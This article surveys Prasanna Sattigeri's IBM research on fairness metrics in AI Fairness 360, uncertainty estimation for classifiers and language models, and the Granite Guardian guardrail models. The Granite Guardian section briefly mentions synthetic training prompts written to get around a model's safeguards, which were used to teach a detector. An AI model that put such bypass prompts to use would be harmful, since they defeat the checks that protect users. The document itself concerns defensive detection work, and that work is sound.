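# Prasanna Sattigeri's work on trustworthy AI, uncertainty and guardrail models at IBM

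## Sattigeri's work at IBM and the AI Fairness 360 toolkit

Prasanna Sattigeri is a machine-learning researcher at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. Much of his published work since 2018 deals with checks on AI systems. At first this meant measuring whether a model treats groups of people differently. He later worked on estimating the uncertainty in a model's answers and, more recently, on detecting false or harmful text.

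Sattigeri trained as an electrical engineer, first at the National Institute of Technology in India and then at Arizona State University, where he worked on sensors and signal processing and received his doctorate in December 2014. He spent the next year as a software engineer at Yelp and joined IBM in December 2015. In January 2026, his *Curriculum Vitae* listed him as a Principal Research Scientist and included papers as recent as October 2025. The MIT-IBM lab's profile page, *Prasanna Sattigeri*, still lists his older title, Research Staff Member.

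Nearly all of this work has many authors, so the wording of Sattigeri's CV helps identify his role. It lists him as lead researcher for Granite Guardian, IBM's family of models for flagging risky text, and IBM Research also credits him with leading the project in *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. He is also a principal investigator on two joint projects with MIT professors, one with Gregory Wornell on trustworthy learning from limited data and one with David Sontag on decisions that people and AI systems share. The CV uses the weaker phrase "contributed to" for three open-source toolkits, AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360 and Uncertainty Quantification 360. The last is a collection of methods for measuring how unsure a model is.

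### Classifiers, thresholds and guardrails

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, such as "will repay" and "will not repay" for loan applicants. Many classifiers first produce a confidence score, the probability that the model assigns to its own label. A threshold then turns the score into a decision. If the threshold for approval is 0.5, an applicant whose score for repaying is 0.62 gets the loan.

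The threshold determines which mistakes the system makes. Suppose a classifier checks 1,000 messages for abuse, and 100 of them are abusive. If it flags 90 of those 100, its recall (or true positive rate) is 90%. If it also flags 45 of the 900 harmless messages, its false positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless messages. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better model.

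A language model is trained to continue text, and people use it to answer questions, write, and operate software tools. Its output can contain hallucinations, which are content that is false or unsupported by the material given to the model. A guardrail model is a separate model that checks a language model's input or output for a specified risk and flags it. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presents a suite of guardrail models for use with any language model. A guardrail model works as a classifier, so its recall and false positive rate are measured as they are for any other classifier.

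The fairness work started from classifiers that help decide about people, in lending, hiring and sentencing.

### What AI Fairness 360 measures

IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free Python library, in September 2018. A team in the United States and India built it as a summer project, according to IBM Research's launch post, *Introducing AI Fairness 360*. The technical paper, *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), came out a month later. It lists its eighteen authors alphabetically, so Sattigeri's position doesn't show how much he contributed. The number of commits (saved changes to the code) gives a rough indication. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a 2025 record of the project's history, counts 358 commits, including 26 by Sattigeri. Samuel Hoffman made 160, and nobody else made more than Sattigeri. Commits are a poor measure of who had the ideas, but these counts are consistent with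 the CV's "contributed to".

In the toolkit, a favourable label is an outcome that benefits the person, such as getting a loan. A protected attribute, such as race or sex, divides people into groups, and the privileged group is the one with a historical advantage. Which label is favourable and which group is privileged depends on the application. In the COMPAS data, which come from a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the favourable label is "did not reoffend", and Bellamy and colleagues treat women as the privileged group.

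Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision by the model and Y = 1 for a favourable true outcome. Three of the metrics are then:

Statistical parity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | unprivileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | privileged)

Disparate impact = P(Ŷ = 1 | unprivileged) / P(Ŷ = 1 | privileged)

Equal opportunity difference = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, unprivileged) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, privileged)

Statistical parity difference and disparate impact both compare how often two groups get the good outcome. Statistical parity difference subtracts one group's rate from the other's, so perfect parity gives 0, while disparate impact divides the rates, so perfect parity gives 1. Analysts can also compute both on the training data, using the recorded outcomes in place of the model's decisions. Equal opportunity difference needs a model as well as true outcomes because it compares recall across groups. In lending, recall is, among people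 who would repay, the share the model approves.

A fourth metric, average odds difference, is the mean of the gap in recall and the gap in false positive rate. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if the unprivileged group's recall is 10 points lower and its false positive rate is 10 points higher, the metric is 0. The toolkit also includes a version that averages the absolute values of the gaps, which avoids this problem.

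Suppose a lender has decided 100 loan applications. In group A, the privileged group, it approved 36 of 60 applicants, a rate of 0.60. In group B, it approved 12 of 40, a rate of 0.30. The statistical parity difference is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. The disparate impact is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5, meaning group B's approval rate is half of group A's.

### Three places to intervene

A developer who wants to shrink that gap can change the training data, the training procedure or the model's predictions. The choice depends largely on what the developer has access to. Someone who bought a model and sees just its outputs can change only the predictions.

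The first release had nine mitigation algorithms, most of which other researchers had already published. Four alter the data. One of these, the disparate impact remover, edits feature values to make the groups more similar while preserving each person's rank within their group. Two change the training. In adversarial debiasing, for instance, a second model is trained to predict the protected attribute from the classifier's predictions, while the classifier is trained to be accurate and to make that attribute harder to predict. The remaining three adjust the predictions. Reject option classification changes only predictions near the threshold, where the classifier is least certain, giving the favourable outcome to the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to the privileged group.

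Sattigeri's own research from the time is among the methods that work on data. He is first author of *Fairness GAN*, a 2019 paper on generating datasets with fairness properties using a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces artificial examples and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, is the easiest of the nine to follow by hand. It leaves every record as it is and gives each one a weight, so that some count for more in training. The weight is

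w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the loan example, 48 of the 100 applicants were approved, so P(approved) = 0.48.

| Combination | Applicants | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 36 | 0.60 × 0.48 = 0.288 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 28.8 |
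| A, rejected | 24 | 0.60 × 0.52 = 0.312 | 0.24 | 1.30 | 31.2 |
| B, approved | 12 | 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.192 | 0.12 | 1.60 | 19.2 |
| B, rejected | 28 | 0.40 × 0.52 = 0.208 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 20.8 |

An approved applicant from group B now counts twice as much as one from group A. The weighted approval rate is 0.48 in both groups (28.8 / 60 in group A and 19.2 / 40 in group B), so the parity difference is 0 and disparate impact is 1.

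That result holds for the weighted data, but a classifier trained on them may still favour group A, because income or address can carry much of the same information as group membership. The same caution applies to a demonstration in the AI Fairness 360 paper, which measured the improvement in the data before any classifier had made a decision. The demonstration used US census records, with high income as the favourable label and women as the unprivileged group. Reweighing changed the parity difference in held-out data from −0.2021 to −0.0119.

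### How the methods did in tests

Bellamy and colleagues also tested trained classifiers on three standard datasets: the census records (45,222 people), German credit records (1,000) and COMPAS (6,167). They randomly split each dataset 25 times into training, validation and test sets, and mostly trained two common types of classifier with and without each mitigation algorithm. They then plotted four fairness metrics against balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each of the two outcomes.

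Reweighing and a related method, optimized pre-processing, performed best on the census data, improving fairness considerably with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification also improved fairness, but it reduced accuracy significantly. The paper calls this method "brittle", though it recommends it to people who can change only a model's predictions. Two other methods that adjust predictions had little effect.

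The spread of the results matters as much as the ranking. The fairness metrics varied far more than accuracy across random splits, most of all on the small German dataset. A team that measures fairness only once, on one split of a thousand records, may therefore mistake random variation for a real effect.

### Release and upkeep

Sources differ on the number of metrics in the toolkit. Dar (2018), in *IBM Open Sources Comprehensive Python Toolkit for Detecting & Fighting Bias*, reported 30 in the week of the launch, while the October paper gives 71. The gap may come partly from different ways of counting, since the code can turn a single error rate into a difference, a ratio and so on. The toolkit has gained algorithms since then, and the AI Fairness 360 project page now lists 15, along with a version for the R language.

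In 2020, IBM gave up sole ownership of the toolkit by donating it to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation, LF AI (2020), along with AI Explainability 360 and a library for defending models against attack. AI Explainability 360 collects methods for explaining a model's predictions. Some explain a single decision, some describe a model's overall behaviour, and some build models simple enough to read directly. IBM's slogan for it is "one explanation does not fit all", because a doctor and a patient, for example, want different things from an explanation.

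Development of AI Fairness 360 has since slowed almost to a stop. The newest version, 0.6.1, dates from 8 April 2024 according to piwheels' *aif360*, and PyPI, the main Python package index, listed nothing newer as of October 2026. Ecosyste.ms counted two commits in the year before its 2025 snapshot, and Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* shows another code change in November 2025 and 210 open issues. The project page lists support for Python only up to version 3.11. People still install the toolkit. Ecosyste.ms put downloads at about 21,600 a month, though an unknown share of those come from automated systems.

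### Who picks the metric?

Fairness metrics can conflict. Suppose the 0.60 and 0.30 in the loan example are true repayment rates, and a perfect classifier approves exactly the people who will repay. Its equal opportunity difference is 0 because everyone who will repay gets a loan, but its statistical parity difference is still −0.30. If the classifier must instead approve 48% of each group with as few errors as possible, it turns away about seven people in group A who would have repaid and approves about seven in group B who will not. The statistical parity difference becomes 0, but recall is now 0.8 in group A and 1.0 in group B, so the equal opportunity difference rises to +0.2.

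Bellamy and colleagues cite a 2017 proof that no model can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. This conflict also arises in practice. They describe the public dispute over COMPAS between the news organisation ProPublica and the tool's maker, Northpointe, as a disagreement about which metric was right. In their own tests the four metrics mostly moved together, which is reassuring about those datasets but doesn't contradict the proof.

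The choice of metric depends on a view about where the data came from. A short book from O'Reilly, written in collaboration with IBM, contrasts two such views using university admissions. Under "what you see is what you get", SAT scores reflect real differences in ability between groups of applicants. Under "we're all equal", the groups have the same abilities. Edwin Wenink's notes on the toolkit, *AI Fairness 360*, summarise IBM's guidance: statistical parity difference and disparate impact suit someone who holds that all groups are equal, and average odds difference suits someone who trusts the data. Some other metrics, such as the ratio of the two groups' overall error rates, are tied to neither view. No one can determine which view is correct from the loan table, even with software that computes 71 metrics from it.

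The toolkit's makers concede in their paper that no single metric is best in every context and that users must choose by "subject matter expertise and worldview", though they say a wide selection at least leaves users free to choose well. They add that the metrics cover only who receives which benefits and leave out other parts of justice, such as compensation for past harm. In guidance that Wenink quotes, IBM restricts the toolkit to allocation and risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, and even there calls it "only a starting point to a broader discussion among multiple stakeholders".

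This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses IBM of claiming to have automated fairness. It also leaves the hard part to users, and there is some evidence of how they handle it. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched eleven industry practitioners try AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's equivalent, Fairlearn, for the first time. (Manish Nagireddy, then at Carnegie Mellon University, later joined IBM and worked on Granite Guardian.) The participants had to build a model to help decide which Portuguese secondary school pupils should get extra tutoring, and to think aloud while using the toolkits.

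Nine of the eleven people considered sex a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine deleted or ignored sensitive columns, and none asked whether other columns might act as proxies for them. Of seven people who set out to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Most copied the documentation's examples when writing code, and only one tried to reason through what a particular metric or attribute would imply.

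The study was small, with eleven people in an hour-long session, and the time limit must have encouraged copying. But the participants said they would do the same at work. In an accompanying survey, 14 of the 24 people who answered the question agreed that they would look for the fastest available fix, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Sharing out tutoring is also an allocation problem with an obvious protected attribute. IBM recommends the toolkit for such problems, so use outside its intended scope doesn't explain the results.

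Other interviews support this. The review *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reports that Yildirim and colleagues spoke to 31 industry professionals and found that AI guidelines give too little help in the first stages of design, when a team decides what its system should predict.

IBM's team ran into a version of this problem before the launch. Early mock-ups of the toolkit's online demonstration asked visitors to pick a dataset, a protected attribute and a metric, which overwhelmed even people who knew AI. The team changed the first step to a choice between three datasets and showed five metrics side by side. That works for a demonstration, but a lender still has to decide which metric to act on. Deng and colleagues suggest building warnings and checklists into the toolkit where people tend to make mistakes. A warning when someone deletes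 the column for sex would have been relevant to most of their participants, and it wouldn't require anyone to settle which definition of fairness is right.

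## Measuring how uncertain a model is, from classifiers to language models

A classifier that approves loans for scores above 0.5 will approve both an applicant who scores 0.51 and one who scores 0.99. Anyone who sees only the decision can't tell how close it was, and the score itself may be wrong. Much of Sattigeri's work since about 2020 has been on producing scores that people can trust, first for classifiers and then for language models.

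A model can be uncertain for two different reasons. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2020), a review with fifteen authors including Sattigeri, explains them using a tool for diagnosing breast cancer. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a medical test is unreliable, two patients with identical results may differ in whether they have cancer, and a better test would help but adding more patients to the training data would not. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If the training data contain few young patients, many different models fit the data about equally well but disagree about young patients, and more records from them would reduce the disagreement.

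A developer can use the distinction to decide whether to get better measurements or more data. It also matters for fairness, because a model tends to have high epistemic uncertainty about groups that are scarce in its training data. Bhatt and colleagues suggest checking for this before deployment, using data that match the people the tool will serve.

### Uncertainty Quantification 360

IBM released Uncertainty Quantification 360 (UQ360), a free Python toolkit, in June 2021. Sattigeri is listed as one of seven equal contributors to the technical paper, Ghosh, Liao and colleagues (2021), *Uncertainty Quantification 360*. Only he and his IBM colleague Q. Vera Liao wrote the launch post, so it is a better guide to his own views. Datanami's *IBM's Uncertainty Quantification 360 Toolkit Boosts Trust in AI* (2021) reprints the first part of the post.

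Sattigeri and Liao begin with a self-driving car that confidently mistakes the side of a lorry for bright sky and doesn't brake. They also describe a chatbot that gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy, leaving a patient without medication, and a nurse who accepts an AI system's skin disease diagnoses when it is confident and refers the other patients to a dermatologist. Of sepsis, they write, "If the model produces unreliable uncertainty estimates, patients may die." They argue that explanations show how a model works, while uncertainty estimates show where it is likely to fail. They also warn, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *IBM is teaching AI models to express how confident they are* (2021), that an ill-suited method can itself mislead users, so developers should always check the quality of the estimates before deploying a system.

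The toolkit had 11 methods at launch, according to insideHPC's *IBM Releases AI Toolkit for Deep Learning Uncertainties* (2021). Some are intrinsic, meaning the model produces an uncertainty estimate along with its prediction. Quantile regression, for example, can predict the 5th and 95th percentiles of a house's price. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number, and the spread of predictions across plausible weights gives the epistemic uncertainty.

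Extrinsic methods work on models that are already trained. One method trains a second model, called a meta-model, to estimate how far off the first is likely to be. This suits a team that bought its model or can't afford to retrain it. Sattigeri co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced another extrinsic method, in which an auxiliary model predicts intervals that help calibrate the main one.

When a model predicts a number, UQ360 measures how often the true value falls inside the predicted interval (coverage) and how wide the intervals are. Both measures are necessary, since an interval from zero to a billion dollars contains every house price. But the sample code in the paper and on the project page, IBM's *UQ360*, chooses between models by coverage alone and treats higher as better, which favours wide intervals.

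Readers can misunderstand even a good estimate of uncertainty. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of German and American participants couldn't say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the biggest risk of getting a disease. Words can mislead too. Readers of the UN climate panel's reports took "very likely" to mean a probability of around 60%, when the panel meant more than 90%. Bhatt and colleagues recommend giving words and numbers together, using the same denominator for risks that people will compare, and stating the chances of both good and bad outcomes. UQ360 offers formats ranging from a single confidence score to a dot plot in which each dot represents an equal share of the probability. *A Survey on Uncertainty Toolkits for Deep Learning* (2022), an outside review, calls UQ360's guidance on choosing methods and communicating results "a step in the right direction".

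The launch post's title claims that the toolkit "boosts trust in AI", but Bhatt and colleagues more cautiously call for "appropriate trust, rather than blindly enhancing trust". They warn that showing uncertainty could backfire. If the error bars on a cancer prediction are so wide that many healthy patients fall within them, doctors may start overriding the tool every time. They also acknowledge that researchers know little about how people use the two kinds of uncertainty when making decisions.

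UQ360 doesn't seem to have had much maintenance. In May 2026 its project page still described the library as "in development", listed support only for Python 3.7, and showed no published releases.

### Calibration error

A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

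ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 70% are right, and 50 with confidence 0.6, of which 60% are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.20 in the first group and equals it in the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

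A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. The model in this example is right on 65 of the 100 answers. If it gave every answer a confidence of 0.65, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would no longer help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Calibration matters most when someone acts on the probability. Bhatt and colleagues suppose that missing a cancer is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm. The policy with the least expected harm is then to report cancer whenever its probability exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. If a model outputs 0.5% for patients whose true risk is 3%, they would go home under this policy.

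A model that is calibrated in the laboratory may not stay calibrated once deployed. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, identifies the main difficulty as distribution shift, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on.

### Who benefits when a model abstains?

The nurse in the launch post relies on selective classification, in which a model answers when it is confident and abstains otherwise. Abstaining usually raises accuracy on the cases the model does answer, but it can also widen the accuracy gap between groups, as a made-up example shows.

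| | Right before abstaining | Cases kept | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Group B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 50 | 38 (76%) |
| Both | 170 of 200 (85%) | 100 | 87 (87%) |

Overall accuracy, shown in the bottom row, rises by two points, which looks like an improvement by itself, but the gap between the groups grows from 10 points to 22, and group B does worse than before. The model's confidence predicts its errors well in group A but poorly in group B.

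Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), with Sattigeri as fourth author, address this problem in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*. The features a model extracts from each case satisfy sufficiency if also knowing the person's group would not help predict the outcome. A given level of confidence then carries the same risk of error in both groups.

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that Sattigeri also co-wrote, extends the idea to models that predict numbers. If sufficiency holds, and the model predicts the average outcome for a case and abstains where outcomes vary most, every group's error falls as the model abstains more. The proof requires sufficiency to hold exactly, but a trained network will probably approximate it at best. Reporting accuracy by group at each level of abstention is an easy check that doesn't depend on the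 theorem.

### A shortcut that fails

Measuring epistemic uncertainty properly tends to take a lot of computation. A standard approach is to train several models and see where they disagree. Evidential deep learning is meant to provide the same information from one network in a single pass. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities, whereas an evidential one outputs a distribution over possible sets. A narrower distribution is supposed to mean that the model has more evidence.

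Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, show that the width usually means nothing of the kind. Sattigeri is fifth of the seven authors. They prove that several popular training objectives are equivalent, and that all of them push the network towards a fixed target. In the common version, the network outputs one positive number per class, and a larger total means a narrower distribution. The target for each class is

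1 + (true probability of the class) / λ

where λ is a setting that the developer chooses. With two classes whose true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and λ = 0.01, the targets are 71 and 31. They are 71 and 31 whether the network learns from a thousand images or a million. Epistemic uncertainty ought to shrink towards zero as data accumulate, and here it stays put. The aleatoric estimate fails as well, because it changes with λ when it should depend only on the noise in the data.

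The theorem describes a perfectly trained network with unlimited data, but experiments on real data agreed with it. As the training set grew, accuracy rose while the supposed epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. Earlier work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues had found part of the problem, and Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, also argue that the learned uncertainty doesn't match what it should represent. Six of the seven researchers behind *Mirage* had themselves published an uncertainty method based on the same family of distributions a year earlier.

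Evidential methods do well on one popular test, spotting inputs unlike the training data. Shen and colleagues explain this by showing that the training closely resembles that of an existing type of detector, which learns to give high totals to familiar inputs and low totals to strange ones. They still consider the methods usable for this task. For real uncertainty estimates, they propose training many models on random subsets of the data and training one network to reproduce the spread of the models' predictions. This was among the best methods on two standard image datasets, but training so many models requires much of the computation that evidential learning was meant to avoid.

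### Thermometer

Retraining a large language model many times is out of the question for nearly everyone, so researchers have looked for ways to correct the confidence of a finished model. The simplest is temperature scaling. A model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a positive number, τ:

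probability of an answer = e^(its logit / τ) / (sum of e^(logit / τ) over all answers)

With logits of 4 and 2, the first answer gets a probability of 0.88 at τ = 1 and 0.73 at τ = 2. It remains the most probable answer at any temperature, so the method leaves accuracy unchanged. Developers normally choose τ by testing values on questions with known answers, but someone using a language model for a new task often has no such questions.

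*Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) predicts the temperature instead. Sattigeri is fourth of the six authors, and his *Curriculum Vitae* describes him as leading research on calibrating language models. Thermometer is a small neural network that takes the language model's internal representation of a prompt, from which the model also computes its logits, and outputs a temperature. For a new task, the method averages these temperatures over a collection of prompts and uses the average for all of them. The network learns from other tasks that have known answers, and training adjusts it so that the averaged temperature makes those answers as probable as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme temperatures.

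For free-form questions, the team had the language model write an answer, then prompted it with a yes-or-no question about whether that answer was correct. Thermometer calibrates the probability of "yes".

Most of the tests used Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat with 7 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, the team trained Thermometer on 56 subjects, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every subject. On MRQA, which has free-form answers, they trained on six datasets and tested on six others. The average calibration errors were:

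| Method | MMLU | MRQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| Asking the model to state its confidence | 0.315 | 0.130 |
| One temperature fitted on other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted on the test task's own answers | 0.062 | 0.029 |

Thermometer reduced the error in all 57 MMLU subjects and came close to the method in the last row, which, unlike Thermometer, has access to the answers. It clearly beat a single temperature borrowed from other tasks on MMLU, but its lead was within the noise on MRQA and on 23 datasets from a third benchmark, BIG-bench. With a different model, Google's FLAN-T5-XL, Thermometer beat the borrowed temperature on 20 of those 23 datasets.

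It slows the language model by only about 0.5%, and a version trained on the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the 13- and 70-billion-parameter ones. However, its advantage over ordinary temperature scaling disappears once a user has about thirty labelled answers from the new task, which many organisations could produce in an afternoon.

In the yes-or-no version, a shared temperature also can't correct how answers rank by confidence. Dividing all the logits by the same number changes every confidence but keeps the answers in the same order, so a false answer that had higher confidence than a true one still will afterwards.

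### Answers that are confident but wrong

Thermometer needs access to a model's internals, which companies selling a model as an online service usually withhold. Sattigeri co-wrote two related papers in 2024. In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate a model's confidence using only prompts and the model's replies. In *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues score the individual claims in long answers, because a single score is of little use when some claims may be true and others false. They sample several answers to the same prompt, link each answer to the claims it supports, and assign higher confidence to claims near the centre of the resulting graph.

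The graph method is one of many that rely on self-consistency, the idea that if a model keeps giving the same answer, the answer is probably right. The weakness of this idea is that a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The models in these studies are now several generations old, but the weakness isn't specific to them.

Later work has approached the problem in at least two ways. One is to change the training. A group at MIT developed RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which trains a language model to give a confidence score with each answer, as Techstrong.ai reports in *With an excess of confidence, Large Language Models (LLMs) can lie*. The other is to measure disagreement between different models, which Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) do without any training in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*.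 Their paper comes from MIT, with a co-author and some funding from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, but Sattigeri isn't an author.

They define three quantities, using a measure of how similar two answers are in meaning:

Aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

Total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers

Epistemic = total − aleatoric

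Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Its aleatoric uncertainty is 0, and the answer would be judged safe by a self-consistency check. If the answer's average similarity to other models' answers is 0.4, the total and epistemic uncertainty are both 0.6, and the answer looks suspect.

The meanings of "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have shifted a little since the 2020 review. A question about someone's year of birth has one correct answer and no noise. A model that gives a different year each time lacks knowledge, yet Hamidieh and colleagues count the variation as aleatoric. Their epistemic term is better understood as disagreement between models than as a measure of everything a model doesn't know.

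The main experiments used five models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks including question answering, translation, summarisation and arithmetic. Lead author Kimia Hamidieh told MIT EECS that the team had tried more complicated ways of choosing the models, but that taking them from different companies worked best (*A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*). To keep the comparison fair, the team used ten answers for each method, all from one model for self-consistency and two from each of the five models for total uncertainty.

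They scored the methods by AUC, here the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Total uncertainty beat self-consistency on average on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and smaller on arithmetic and on questions with many acceptable answers. With Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, total uncertainty averaged 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of eleven rival methods. That rival was a centrality measure of the kind Jiang and colleagues use, though they designed theirs for separate claims in long answers.

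On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the AUC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The benefit is smaller when a user wants to discard doubtful answers. On HotpotQA, accuracy after dropping the most uncertain 20% of answers was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with self-consistency. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, total uncertainty did worse, with 73.0% against 75.0% for self-consistency.

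Disagreement is most informative when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot, and the method then reports uncertainty where nothing is wrong. The method can also miss errors, which is harder to notice. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and if all five have learned the same false claim, they will agree and the method will report low uncertainty.

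## How Granite Guardian detects harmful and hallucinated text, and how well

Comparing several models' answers can't expose a mistake that all of them make. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for each question and gives both to a language model. Its answer can then be checked against the documents, which are a firmer reference than other models' answers. The answer is grounded if the documents support every claim in it.

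Granite Guardian, the guardrail project that Sattigeri leads, checks text for groundedness and for harmful content such as violence, profanity and social bias. When IBM released it in October 2024, comparable models mostly did only one of these. Sattigeri is the last of 22 authors on the technical paper and one of four corresponding authors.

### From text to verdict

In one example from the paper by Padhi and colleagues, the source passage gives 16 July 1964 as the date Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat*, and 24 December 1922 as Mekas's date of birth. A language model answers that Mekas first showed the film on 24 December 1922. Every name and date in that answer appears in the passage, so a program that only looked for matching words would miss the error.

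To check the answer, a developer puts it into a template with the passage and a definition of the risk. Here the risk is that the answer contains claims that the passage contradicts or doesn't support. The template begins with an instruction to act as a safety agent and ends with a question about whether the risk is present. The model must answer "Yes" if it is and "No" if it isn't, so the correct verdict on the Warhol answer is "Yes".

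The verdict comes with a score. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Granite Guardian takes the 20 most probable tokens, adds up the probabilities of all the variants of "Yes", such as "yes" and "YES", and does the same for "No". Then

risk = total for Yes / (total for Yes + total for No)

If the probabilities of the Yes variants total 0.60 and those of the No variants total 0.35, the risk score is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. The remaining 0.05 belongs to other tokens and is ignored. A developer would flag this text with a threshold of 0.5 but not with one of 0.7. Padhi and colleagues list no calibration metric for their tests, so we can't assume that 63% of texts with this score are risky.

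Because the definition is part of the input, developers can write their own without retraining the model. In an example from IBM's documentation, the model uses a definition of personal information to flag a message containing a social security number. The first release included definitions for ten risks. Three concern RAG: whether the retrieved documents are relevant to the question, whether the answer is grounded in them, and whether the answer addresses the question.

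Later versions also check tool calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on a video. The tool requires the video's number under the name "aweme_id", but the language model sends it as "video_id", so Granite Guardian flags the call.

Versions 3.3 and 4.1 can write out their reasoning before the verdict. For the Warhol answer, version 3.3 copied the relevant sentences, wrote that the 1922 date is Mekas's birthday, and marked "on December 24, 1922" as the error. A person reviewing flagged answers can then go straight to the faulty phrase.

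### Training data

IBM made the first version by further training its 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.0 language models on labelled examples. The team got better results starting from models already trained to follow instructions than from the raw ones. They suspect that the instruction-following models had already learned to tell acceptable text from unacceptable text during safety training.

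To create the human-labelled data, the team took opening messages from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations about harmful topics, and had three language models write replies, producing 7,000 pairs of prompt and response. Three people independently labelled the prompt and the response in each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned categories such as bias or violence.

Next, an early version of Granite Guardian scored 11,000 more examples, and the team selected 1,000 on which the model seemed uncertain for people to label. They wanted 400 responses that the model had classified as unsafe and 600 that it had classified as safe. Because it had classified only 409 as unsafe, the team had to use nearly all of them, so uncertainty can have affected little except which 600 safe responses they chose.

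Language models wrote the synthetic examples, and people labelled about 2,000 pairs of them. Some prompts sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. These prompts train the detector not to react to single words. Others are harmful, including some written to get around a model's safeguards.

To train Granite Guardian to detect ungrounded answers, the team took question-answering datasets and had a language model write plausible wrong answers. One source document describes Peggy Seeger, an American folk singer who lived in Britain for more than 30 years and married the singer Ewan MacColl. The correct answer to a question about the nationality of MacColl's wife is "American", but the language model wrote "British", a mistake a careless reader could easily make.

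### The first results

Padhi and colleagues pooled eight public datasets to compare how well Granite Guardian, Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma detect harm. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the table shows the version of each with the highest AUC.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
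|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
| Llama Guard 2, 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| ShieldGemma, 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

The larger Granite Guardian has the best AUC and F1. Llama Guard produces fewer false positives but misses more harmful text. ShieldGemma's recall is very low partly because the team ran it with only its policy on dangerous content, while the datasets also contain hate, sexual material and other harms.

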